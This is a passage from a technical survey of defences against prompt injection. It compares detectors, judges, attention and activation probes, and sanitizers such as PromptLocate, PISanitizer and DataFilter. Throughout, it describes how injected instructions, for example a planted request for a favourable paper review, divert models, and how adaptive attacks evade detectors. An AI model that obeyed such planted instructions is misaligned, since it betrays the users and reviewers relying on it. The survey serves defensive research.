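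Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. The model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta changed the training method to penalise overconfidence on harmless text. On Meta's private set of jailbreaks, the share caught at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% for version 1 to 97.5% for version 2. The AUC, which was already near its maximum, rose from 0.987 to 0.998.

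The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, which its model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (Meta, 2024), defines as commands that seem out of place or instructions directed at a language model. The example is a casual aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to check users' messages only for jailbreaks but third-party text for both, because documents shouldn't normally contain prompt-like text. Version 2 dropped the injection label because Meta had found it "too broad to be useful".

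That is understandable, since manuals, emails and forms are full of instructions. But a sentence asking for a favourable review closely resembles Meta's old example and doesn't try to override anything, so it is benign by Prompt Guard 2's definition. When this detector passes a document, it has found no explicit override attempt, but the document may still contain an injected instruction. Willison warned about this gap in 2024.

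Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector both accept at most 512 tokens at a time, which is less than a page of most papers. A filter using either one would have to split the reviewer's paper into about 40 segments. PromptShield's larger version is based on Llama 3.1, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A single detector's results can vary greatly from test to test. Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of injections hidden in documents at a false positive rate of 1%, while Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% at about the same rate. The second version of Protect AI's detector scored 93.6% on Akhi's held-out test, but caught only 2% of the attacks in PromptShield's test at a false positive rate of 1%.

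In *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026), Fomin investigated one cause. Developers usually combine several public datasets, shuffle them, and set part of the mixture aside for testing. The test examples are new to the detector but come from the same sources as the training examples.

Suppose we have three datasets: harmless office emails, role-playing jailbreaks, and emails with injected commands. In an ordinary split, the detector trains on some examples from each. It could learn to recognise the injected emails by how their collectors formatted the subject line and still classify the test examples correctly. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the detector on the first two datasets and tests it on the third. A detector that has learned "emails are harmless and role-play is malicious" will classify every injected command as harmless. The procedure then repeats with each of the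 other datasets left out in turn.

Fomin applied this to 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. The main classifiers were probes that read a language model's activations, so the exact figures may not hold for text encoders, though encoders learn from the same sort of data. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary split gave an AUC of 0.996, and leaving whole datasets out of training gave 0.912, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. With three other language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The probe correctly classified 99.2% of harmless office emails from the company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 82.6% when it had not, which means it flagged about one in six.

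To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin broke the activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier gives each feature a weight. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out of training, the feature keeps only 20% of its weight and probably reflects something peculiar to that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) kept less than half their weight in at least one such test. The cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable ones gave between 14% and 56%. Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the results because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better didn't close the gap either.

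Fomin also tested detectors that companies already offer. On injected instructions in material such as emails and tables, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, Meta's harmful-content classifier Llama Guard caught 27.4%, and a general language model asked to judge whether each text was safe caught 7.1%. Llama Guard's result is not very surprising, because it is mainly designed to catch openly harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4% of harmless texts, and the probe caught just 20.5% of injected instructions when set to the same false positive rate. Protect AI's detector caught 8%. A detector from the company deepset caught nearly everything, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

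### Thresholds that do not transfer

The best threshold for a detector also depends on the data. In Fomin's tests it ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Someone who sets the threshold on one kind of text and uses the detector on another may therefore get far more false alarms than expected, or miss attacks that the detector correctly scored above harmless text.

Akinrele and Gowda tested this directly in a study published in May 2026. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts, chose each detector's threshold using 149 more, and kept that threshold fixed on three outside test sets. The detectors included DeBERTa, a similar encoder, RoBERTa, and a much simpler method that counts words and pairs of words. They also combined some of these detectors with their own keyword-style rules, which they call structural signals because many look for attempts to change who is giving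 the orders.

No detector was best on every test. One test set paired attacks with harmless prompts that contained typical attack words. A detector that counted words had the best overall score there, 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for DeBERTa. But when Akinrele and Gowda allowed only 1% false positives, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word counter 23%, though DeBERTa's figure is unreliable because it varied widely with the training sample. On the largest test set, of 3,986 prompts, none of the detectors they had trained caught more than 12% of attacks at that false positive rate.

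A detector that ranks prompts well can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. On the largest test set, RoBERTa was better at ranking attacks above harmless prompts than a simpler detector based on the meaning of the text, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.80. But at the thresholds chosen earlier, its overall score was worse, 0.64 against 0.72. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning that a score of 0.9, for example, doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of an attack, but they didn't test this separately.

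The structural signals helped a little in some cases and did harm in others. Adding them to RoBERTa raised the share of attacks caught on the broadest test set from 43.6% to 45.6%, at 1% false positives. On the set with misleading harmless prompts, adding simple keyword flags to word counting cut the share caught from 23% to about 1%, and then adding the structural signals barely raised it. The main advantage of such rules may be that a moderator can see which one matched.

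Anyone installing a detector should set its threshold using their own documents. Choosing a threshold that gives a particular false positive rate requires only harmless examples, which a conference or an employer has in abundance. It takes many, because at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless texts produce only about ten false alarms. Measuring how many attacks the detector then misses is harder, since few organisations have a representative collection of attacks on their own systems.

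## Detectors that watch how a language model reacts to the text

Classifiers such as Prompt Guard learn from past attacks and often miss attacks that look different. A general language model has a broader grasp of instructions because its developers trained it to follow them. Several detectors therefore run the suspect text through such a model. They may prompt the model to judge the text, check whether the text keeps it from completing a simple task, or read its activations.

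### Asking a model for a verdict

The easiest way to use a language model as a detector is to ask it whether a text contains an injected instruction. This requires no training on attacks and no access to the model's weights, so a developer can use a commercial model. The model responds to meaning as well as wording, and the developer can tell it what the user wants. For example, given a reviewer's request for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, the model could detect that a sentence asking AI reviewers for a favourable report does not belong in the paper.

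Small models often judge badly, though. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether harmless texts contained injected instructions, without mentioning the user's task. It wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of them, depending on the type of text. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem with a judge called PromptArmor, which flagged only 1.3% of harmless texts but missed 45.9% of attacks.

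*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tries to get fairer verdicts by having one model argue that the text is harmless and another argue that it is an injection. A judge model then considers both arguments and decides. The paper compares this method with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from a public contest, in which people tried to manipulate an email assistant, and on 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

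| Model | Attacks caught: single judge | Attacks caught: CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged: single judge | Harmless prompts flagged: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The trial reduced false alarms for Gemma and Llama but made them miss many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. Its opening sentences often indicated its verdict. They suspect, but didn't test, that the single judge relies on a quick reaction that isn't written out, while the trial relies on the model's weaker ability to reason. Another possible explanation is that CourtGuard produces a case for the defence even when the text is plainly an attack.

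The text a judge evaluates can also sway it. An attacker can address the judge directly, supply an innocent explanation, or give it a different task. Telling the judge to ignore such passages helps only partly, because the judge, like the assistant, receives everything as one stream of tokens. Wu and Maslowski chose models they considered capable enough to resist manipulation, but they tested only fixed attacks, not attacks adapted to CourtGuard.

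### Repeating a secret word

If a judge obeys the document instead of answering the question, that is itself evidence of an injected instruction. Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in a 2022 post, makes use of this:

1. The software picks a random key, such as seven letters.
2. It puts an instruction in front of the document, telling a model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
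3. The model answers. It can be a different model from the assistant.
4. If the key is missing from the answer, the software flags the document.

Known-answer detection needs a model that follows injected instructions but isn't distracted by harmless text. A model that resists every injected instruction will repeat the key and let every attack through, while an easily confused model may forget the key after reading harmless text. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method had an AUC of 0.99 with Mistral-7B but 0.27 with Gemma 2 9B on the same dataset. An AUC below 0.5 means that harmless text disrupted Gemma more often than attacks did.

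Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model to be more vulnerable to injected instructions while still repeating the key after harmless text. Their detector, DataSentinel, learns by playing against a simulated attacker who knows how it works. The training objective, in slightly simplified notation, is:

min over g of { mean over task pairs [ max over d′ ( −ℓ(k, g(r + d′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(u + d′)) ) ] + β · mean over tasks [ ℓ(k, g(r + d)) ] }

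The symbols mean the following:

- g is the detection model, and f is the assistant that it protects.
- d is a clean document, and d′ is a version containing an injected instruction.
- k is the key, and r is the instruction to repeat it.
- u is the user's instruction, and y is the output the attacker wants.
- ℓ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular output. It is small when that output is likely.
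- α and β are weights, both normally set to 1. The plus sign inside g and f joins two pieces of text.

Each task pair combines a task a user might want done with one an attacker might want done. The attacker chooses d′ to maximize the expression in round brackets. Its first term, −ℓ(k, g(r + d′)), is largest when the detection model still repeats the key, which lets the document pass. The second term, −α·ℓ(y, f(u + d′)), is largest when the assistant produces the attacker's output. Including both terms stops the simulated attacker from evading the detector with text that has no effect on the assistant.

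The developer then adjusts g to make the whole sum as small as possible. Suppose the detection model gives the key a probability of 0.9 after reading a contaminated paper. The loss is about 0.1, so the first term is −0.1. If training lowers that probability to 0.01, the term falls to −4.6, as the developer wants. The β term prevents the model from giving the key a low probability after clean papers too. If the key's probability after a clean paper dropped from 0.99 to 0.5, the loss in this term would rise from 0.01 to 0.69.

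Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternate between the attacker and the detection model. An automated search looks for one string that makes attacks more effective when placed before the injected instruction. The detection model then trains on the resulting documents and on clean ones. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a rental cost of $0.90. The simulated attacker is weaker than a real one could be, because it can change only that string and must use the same one in every document.

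DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless texts in each of seven tasks and missed at most 7% of any kind of attack. Plain known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of one kind of attack. Liu and colleagues also adapted attacks to DataSentinel, and it missed at most 6% of them in six of the seven tasks. The exception was sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87% of attacks when the user and the attacker both wanted that task done. The attacker was asking for a different answer to the same task, which an attacker can often get by changing the data without giving any instruction. Other researchers have since evaded DataSentinel with stronger adaptive attacks.

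### Watching attention

Generating an answer takes time, and the answer may not show how the text affected the model. A developer who can read a model's internal numbers doesn't need to wait for an answer.

As a language model processes each token, components called attention heads draw information from the tokens before it. Each head divides its attention among those tokens using weights that add up to 1. Hung and colleagues examined these weights at the last token of the input, just before the reply begins. Certain heads gave much of their attention to the user's instruction when the data was harmless, but shifted it to the injected instruction when the data contained an attack. The shift was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

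Attention Tracker first finds the attention heads whose attention to the user's instruction drops during an attack. It compares 30 random sentences with the same sentences followed by a simple command to ignore the earlier instruction. A head qualifies if its average attention to the user's instruction on harmless text, minus four standard deviations, is above its average on attacks plus four standard deviations. For example, a head averaging 0.60 on harmless text and 0.20 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both, qualifies because 0.48 is greater than 0.32. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B qualified, or roughly three.

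For a new document, the detector averages these heads' attention to the user's instruction and flags the document if this average, called the focus score, is below a threshold. On two datasets and five models, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00. The method doesn't require a second model because the assistant computes its attention weights anyway.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for work such as banking. The detector's average AUC was 0.57, slightly better than guessing, though the test had only 51 samples. In the one model the paper examined closely, about 42% of the attention heads tended to put more weight on the user's instruction during these attacks, and Attention Tracker excludes such heads by design.

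Kawasaki and Lee then built a version that uses all the heads and learns a weight for each. It reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo's own attacks, but no more than 0.65 after training on other data. Fomin found the same problem when leaving whole datasets out of training. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, reading attention also raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, though they think a more careful implementation could reduce this.

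### Reading activations

Other detectors use the model's activations. *Get My Drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside material. According to Kawasaki and Lee, the method subtracts the earlier activations from the later ones and gives the difference to simple classifiers at several layers. The idea is that reading a document shouldn't change the model's representation of its task. When Zou and colleagues tested the method, it flagged at most 5% of harmless short texts but missed 31.7% of attacks on average. The miss rate was 3% on the dataset published with the method and as high as 69% on another.

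Zou and colleagues' PIShield gives the document to an open model without the user's request and reads the activations of the last token, which combine information from all the text before it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the document contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 20,000 texts, half of which contained inserted instructions, and kept the probe that did best on held-out examples.

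On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. It missed at most 2% of attacks adapted to it by an automated search with full access to the probe, although the search ran for only 100 steps per attack. The method worked with several models trained to follow instructions. It did not work well at any layer of a model without that training, which suggests that learning to follow instructions creates the signal.

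Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, published in August, offer a geometric explanation. They argue that a model's activations for factual text spread over a large region, because facts are so varied, while training to follow instructions squeezes the activations for instructions into a small one. They call these regions manifolds. Their detector, AEGIS, measures how far a text's activations lie in the direction of the instruction region:

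w ∝ Σᵢ⁻¹(μᵢ − μₖ)

Here μᵢ is the average activation for instructions, μₖ is the average for factual text, and Σᵢ measures how much activations vary among instructions. The vector w contains one weight for each number in the activations. Suppose one number differs by 2 between the two averages and has a variance of 4 among instructions. Another differs by only 1 but has a variance of 0.1. If the two vary independently, their weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.1 = 10. The detector therefore relies mostly on the steadier number and gives less weight to differences that come from how people phrase instructions.

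AEGIS computes such a score at several layers, starting from the middle of the model, and combines the scores. Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a majority vote among three layers. If each layer wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, the vote would wrongly flag only 2.8%. But each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the errors probably overlap, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is optimistic.

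In the main test, on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of attacks for each of eight attack types. The paper's text gives a false positive rate of 0.29%, but its results table gives 2.9%, the figure that fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%. The test used one benchmark of seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection, and the training data included examples of two of the eight attack types.

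Chen and colleagues also report that PIShield flagged 82% of harmless texts in their test, but they trained it on 200 examples instead of the full 20,000. With the full set, it came close to AEGIS, so AEGIS's main advantage is that it needs only a few hundred examples.

### Cost and access

Zou and colleagues measured all the times below except the one for AEGIS, which isn't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues measured it separately. Prompt Guard took about 0.01 seconds.

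| Detector | What it measures | Access needed | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A model's opinion of the text | An ordinary interface | 1.04 |
| DataSentinel | Whether the text stops a vulnerable model from repeating a key | The detection model's weights, for training | 0.75 |
| *Get My Drift?* | How much reading the text changes a model's activations | Activations | 0.52 |
| AEGIS | How closely the activations resemble those for instructions | Activations | About 0.12 |
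| Attention Tracker | How much attention stays on the user's instruction | Attention weights | 0.04 |
| PIShield | Whether the activations show an instruction in the text | Activations | 0.03 |

Plain known-answer detection only requires sending text to a model and reading its reply. Methods that read activations or attention can't be used directly on a commercial model whose provider keeps those values secret, unless the provider runs them. A developer can instead run PIShield on a small open model and send the commercial model only the texts that pass the check. But the check relies on how the small model represents the text, and the commercial model may respond differently.

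### Containing an instruction and changing the task

A text can contain an instruction without diverting a particular model from its task. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey tested how well a model's internal signals distinguish instructions that divert the model from those that are merely present. They gave two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, 2,000 attacks each and used another language model to check which ones had worked. 800 attacks worked on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then measured how well each signal separated the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless texts, and how well it separated the failed attacks from the same texts.

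The table shows the AUC for three of the signals. The role probes, adapted from those Ye and colleagues used to study role tags, measure how closely the model's internal representation of untrusted text resembles that of a system prompt.

| Signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
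| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest this is because a blatant command is easy for a model both to recognise and to refuse. Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that worked, which makes sense because a model has to draw on an injected instruction to follow it.

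The study has some weaknesses. Gupta and Tembey changed several of the methods to fit a common format. They also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. These versions all follow the same recipe, so a signal that detects them may partly be responding to the recipe.

Gupta and Tembey also cite more direct evidence from *BASIS* (2026), in which Qin, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether an attack was present and another to predict whether it would work. The first probe detected attacks with an AUC of 1.000 but scored only 0.707 at telling successful attacks from failed ones, while the second scored 0.953 on that task. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 634 steps in which an agent had read an injected instruction and their probe had detected it. In 47% of these steps, the agent explicitly noted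 the risk but still failed to defend against it.

What a filter should check for depends on the document. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield can wrongly flag documents that contain legitimate instructions, such as manuals. A detector that checks whether the text diverts the model from its task, or a judge that knows the user's task, would suit these documents better.

A filter that checks only for diversion could miss the sentence planted in the reviewer's paper, because a request for a kinder review doesn't take the assistant away from reviewing. Zou and colleagues warn that methods based on a change of task can miss injected instructions similar to the original one, and DataSentinel's failure on sentiment analysis is an example. The filter would also pass a planted sentence that has no effect on the current assistant, even though the next version might follow it.

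## Removing, rewriting or marking suspect passages

Blocking every document that a detector flags is the safest response, but it lets anyone who can add a sentence to a document make that document unusable. One hostile comment could stop assistants from summarising a whole web page. A sanitizer tries to remove the comment and keep the rest of the page.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how defences affect task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark. Under attack, an agent running on GPT-4.1 completed 64.3% of users' tasks with no defence, 29.7% with Protect AI's detector, and 72.0% with the sanitizer the paper proposes. The detector reduced task completion partly because it also flagged 28.4% of harmless material.

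Cleaning a text may leave behind a piece of the instruction that still works, a risk that blocking avoids. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a service's choice between discarding every contaminated text, which fails its users, and using the cleaned text, which leaves a small chance that the attack succeeds. The better choice probably depends on the stakes, since a slightly flattering review does less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

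### Testing growing groups of segments

After a detector flags a text, PromptLocate looks for the injected instruction and any data that comes with it. For example, an attacker may tell the model to classify a sentence and then supply the sentence. That sentence looks like ordinary text, so a detector trained to recognise instructions tends to miss it.

The method has three steps:

1. Split the text into segments. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Within each sentence, the program starts a new segment wherever two neighbouring words have very different embeddings (a cosine similarity below zero).
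2. Find the instruction. The program looks for the shortest opening stretch of the text that the detector flags, and marks the last segment of that stretch as contaminated. It sets this segment aside and repeats the search until the detector passes what is left.
3. Find the data. The program checks the text after each marked segment for a stretch that doesn't fit its surroundings.

The search in step 2 is quick because it halves the range with each test. Suppose a text has 16 segments and the instruction is in the 11th. The detector would pass segments 1 to 8, flag 1 to 12, pass 1 to 10 and flag 1 to 11, so the search would need only four tests.

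Testing groups helps because one instruction can spread over several segments, none of which looks suspicious alone. The detector, a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues retrained on text fragments, still missed 63% of contaminated segments when it tested them one at a time. In one experiment, they mixed seven genuine reviews for each of 30 products with three fake reviews that had an injection split across them. Testing each review separately flagged 44% of the genuine ones and missed 32% of the fakes. PromptLocate's group search, combined with step 3, reduced these errors to 1% and 2%.

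Step 3 uses a contextual inconsistency score. In simplified notation, the score for a suspect stretch is:

score = log P(rest | task, text before) − log P(rest | task, text before, suspect stretch)

P is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to the text after the suspect stretch. Suppose log P is −120 when that text directly follows the text before the stretch, and −126 when the stretch is left in. The score is the difference, 6. A positive score means the stretch makes the later text less likely, so it may not belong there. The program removes the shortest stretch with a positive score, provided that the detector doesn't flag the text around it. If no stretch qualifies, it removes everything up to the next injected instruction or the end of the document.

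This procedure could damage the reviewer's paper. Suppose the sentence before the planted one is "Accuracy rose on all four datasets" and the sentence after it is "The gain disappeared when we removed the largest dataset." The planted sentence comes with no data, but the published algorithm always removes at least one segment after the last instruction it finds, so it could delete "The gain disappeared" too. The assistant would then miss a serious weakness, and the author would still get a kinder review.

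Jia and colleagues' main tests would rarely reveal this problem because they mostly placed the injection at the end of a short text and included data with it. On seven standard language tasks, at least 95% of the words PromptLocate flagged were injected, and it flagged at least 95% of the injected words. Under the strongest of the simple attacks, PromptLocate reduced the model's score on the attacker's task from 0.50 to 0.07 out of 1. Some of the remaining 0.07 comes from wrong answers to the user's task that happen to match what the attacker wanted.

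The cleaned text was usually good enough for the user's task. In spam detection, the model scored 0.89 on the original texts, 0.45 on the contaminated ones and 0.76 on the cleaned ones. Summarisation scores recovered completely, but the score on AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.90 without an attack. PromptLocate is also slow. On a modest graphics processor, it took 10 seconds for a text of 76 words and 22 seconds for one of 356.

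### Following the instruction in order to find it

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) sanitizes documents without relying on a detector. It instructs a helper model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow any instructions in the document. The helper generates a single token, which the system never acts on. The system only measures how much attention the helper gave each token of the document while generating it.

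Llama has many attention heads in each of its 32 layers. For token k of the document, the sanitizer averages the attention within each layer and keeps the highest average:

sₖ = max over layers l of [ (1/H) × Σₕ aₖ,ₗ,ₕ ]

Here a is the attention that head h in layer l gives to token k, and H is the number of heads per layer. Taking the maximum over layers keeps uninformative layers from lowering the score a token gets from a useful one. If a token's attention averages 0.03 across the heads in one layer and 0.001 in each of the other 31, its score is 0.03. Averaging over all the layers would give about 0.002, below the sanitizer's threshold of 0.01.

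Injected tokens are usually adjacent, so the sanitizer looks for runs of tokens. It smooths the scores, finds the peaks, and merges peaks that are fewer than ten tokens apart. It then deletes the run with the highest score if that score is above the threshold. It repeats this process up to five times in case the document contains several injected instructions.

A more compelling instruction draws more of the helper's attention, so the sanitizer is more likely to delete it. A weaker one may survive, but the assistant is more likely to ignore it. The attacker therefore needs an instruction that affects the assistant but not the helper. Geng and colleagues tried six ways to produce one, including an automated search for wording that draws little attention. These attacks succeeded between 35% and 82% of the time without the sanitizer, and at most 4% with it.

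The main tests used documents of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. When the user asked questions about research papers, cleaning reduced the success rate of an attack combining several common tricks from 92% to zero. An automated search for effective wording raised the success rate without cleaning to 96%, which cleaning reduced to 2%. Across all six kinds of task, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time after cleaning. Most of these tests used a small assistant that is easy to fool. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed the combined attack in only 13% of the research papers, so cleaning had less effect to remove.

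The sanitizer took about 1.8 seconds to clean a text of thousands of tokens. In documents without an attack, it deleted less than one token on average, and the assistant's scores didn't change. In contaminated documents, it deleted 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. At those rates, it would remove about 27 of the planted sentence's 30 tokens, along with about seven from the surrounding sentences.

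The sanitizer might also delete the wrong passage. Papers about AI often have an appendix of the prompts used in their experiments. These prompts are commands to a language model, so a helper told to follow any instruction might follow them. If the sanitizer then deleted them, the assistant could wrongly report that the paper doesn't include its prompts.

### Quoting, rewriting and tagging

PromptArmor asks a general language model whether the text contains a prompt injection and, if so, to copy out the injected part. A program then finds those words in the original and deletes them. Models often change the spacing or punctuation when they copy, so the program searches for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them. The method needs no training or access to a model's attention.

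In a long document, that tolerance could cause the program to delete legitimate text, because such a search usually starts at the earliest possible match. If the planted sentence began with "As" and the program allowed gaps of any length, it could delete everything from the first "As" in the paper to the end of the planted sentence. Limiting the gaps to a few characters would prevent this.

PromptArmor's results depend heavily on the model that does the copying. GPT-3.5 didn't recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.2% of attacks. After Shi and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, it missed 15.7%, but its false positive rate rose from almost zero to 11.2%. PromptArmor made almost no mistakes on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, but it missed nearly half the attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that most AgentDojo attacks contain obvious signs, such as a heading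 that calls the message important.

DataFilter writes out a clean copy of the text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a Llama model of 8 billion parameters to do this. The model receives the user's request along with the document, so that it can keep instructions the user needs, such as the items in a to-do list. The training examples came from 19,000 harmless pairs of a request and a text. Each pair appeared once unchanged and three times with a simulated attack. The model learned to minimise this loss:

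L = −log p(clean text | request, received text)

The loss is smallest when the model copies every harmless word and leaves out the injection. Early versions often failed at this, sometimes making up a continuation after deleting an injection instead of copying the rest of the document. Wang and colleagues therefore added examples in which the harmless text breaks off suddenly and the correct copy stops at the same point. Some outputs also repeated endlessly, which a new end marker fixed. Rewriting could break the punctuation that structures a file in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, so the software now cleans each entry separately and then rebuilds the file.

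For the reviewer's paper, DataFilter would have to generate almost 20,000 tokens to leave out 30. It could miscopy any of them, including a number in a results table. A simple program could check for this, because the clean copy should match the original except for deletions.

Two other sanitizers decide separately for each token whether to keep it. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a classifier that tags instructions in the output of an agent's tools. It is meant to remove commands to AI systems and keep instructions to people, such as "reviewers should check Appendix B".

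*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a system that measures the attention from the first 32 tokens of the assistant's answer to each token of the document. A small network turns these measurements into a score for each document token, and the software averages the scores of neighbouring tokens to reduce the effect of any single error. Someone who uses a commercial model without access to its attention weights can run Rennervate on a small open model and pass the cleaned text to the commercial one.

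The methods in this table faced different tests, so the figures don't rank them.

| Sanitizer | Training | Output | Attack success before and after | Effect without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | None | The original minus the quoted passage | 54.5% to 0% | Flagged 0.6% of harmless material |
| DataFilter | About 76,000 examples, a quarter of them clean | A newly written copy | 42.5% to 0% for the strongest attack on AgentDojo | Task performance fell by about 1% |
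| CommandSans | No specialised attack data | The original minus the tagged tokens | Reduced by a factor of 7 to 19 | Minimal loss |
| Rennervate on Llama 3 | 100,000 texts with labelled tokens | The original minus the tagged tokens | 60.8% to 0.2% | Flagged 0.8% of harmless texts |

Wang and colleagues left out attacks whose wording comes from an automated search, because these are harder to mount against commercial models. Zhong and colleagues tested attacks that adapted to Rennervate, and one kind still succeeded 19% of the time on Llama 3.

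### Changing or marking the whole text

Older defences alter the input without trying to find the injected instruction. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 study that tested perplexity filters, also proposed paraphrasing, in which a model rewords the input before the assistant reads it. This can break a string of gibberish that works only in its exact form, but an accurate paraphrase will preserve an injected request for a favourable review. Rewording can also alter technical terms and quotations throughout the paper under review. Zhong and colleagues consider paraphrasing less effective against more advanced attacks.

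Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. One version puts delimiters around the text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. ResumeShield's markers work this way. Another, datamarking, inserts a special character at every word to remind the model that the text is untrusted. A third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, and asks the model to decode it and treat the result only as data.

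All of these methods leave the instruction in the text, so the model still has to resist it. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that delimiters reduced attack success only from 54.5% to 51.5%, while repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced it to 29.9%. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, datamarking reduced attack success from 84.9% to 35.1% on Falcon, but only from 60.8% to 51.3% on Llama 3. Base64 encoding also makes the text a third longer, and any decoding mistake changes its content.

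The next table shows how the invented passage from the reviewer's paper might look after each treatment. The words in square brackets stand for the planted sentence.

| Treatment | What the assistant might receive |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rose on all four datasets. [planted request] The gain disappeared when we removed the largest dataset. |
| PromptLocate, with a wrong deletion | Accuracy rose on all four datasets. when we removed the largest dataset. |
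| PISanitizer, with a leftover fragment | Accuracy rose on all four [fragment of the request] disappeared when we removed the largest dataset. |
| PromptArmor, DataFilter, CommandSans or Rennervate, if nothing goes wrong | Accuracy rose on all four datasets. The gain disappeared when we removed the largest dataset. |
| Paraphrasing | Results improved on each of the four datasets. [the request in other words] Without the largest dataset, the improvement vanished. |
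| Delimiters | «Accuracy rose on all four datasets. [planted request] The gain disappeared when we removed the largest dataset.» |
| Datamarking | Accuracy^rose^on^all^four^datasets.^[planted request, marked the same way]^The^gain^disappeared… |
| Encoding | QWNjdXJhY3kg… |

Marking has an advantage over removal because it deletes nothing. A system can combine the two by marking the text left after removal, in case part of an injected instruction remains.

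### What removal damages

Leftover fragments of an injection can spoil an answer even when the attack fails. Zhong and colleagues compared the assistant's answers to texts cleaned by Rennervate with its answers to the original harmless texts. If cleaning did no damage, a judge would prefer each set of answers about half the time. On texts like those in the training data, the judge preferred the answers to cleaned texts 44% to 47% of the time. But when the user wanted grammar corrected and the injection contained both an instruction and data, this fell to between 2% and 17%, depending on the model. Rennervate had removed most of the instruction but left some of the data. Injections without data did less harm, but the rate was still only around 20%, because one wrongly deleted word can ruin a grammar exercise.

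A sanitizer can also remove instructions that the user needs. Geng and colleagues ran PISanitizer on AgentDojo without any attacks, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 82% to 71%. They found that in 11 of the 13 failures, the sanitizer had deleted a legitimate instruction that the task depended on. One was a request to pay a bill by transfer to a particular account. The text alone doesn't show whether such an account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Geng and colleagues suggest that the sanitizer flag the instruction and a person approve the payment.

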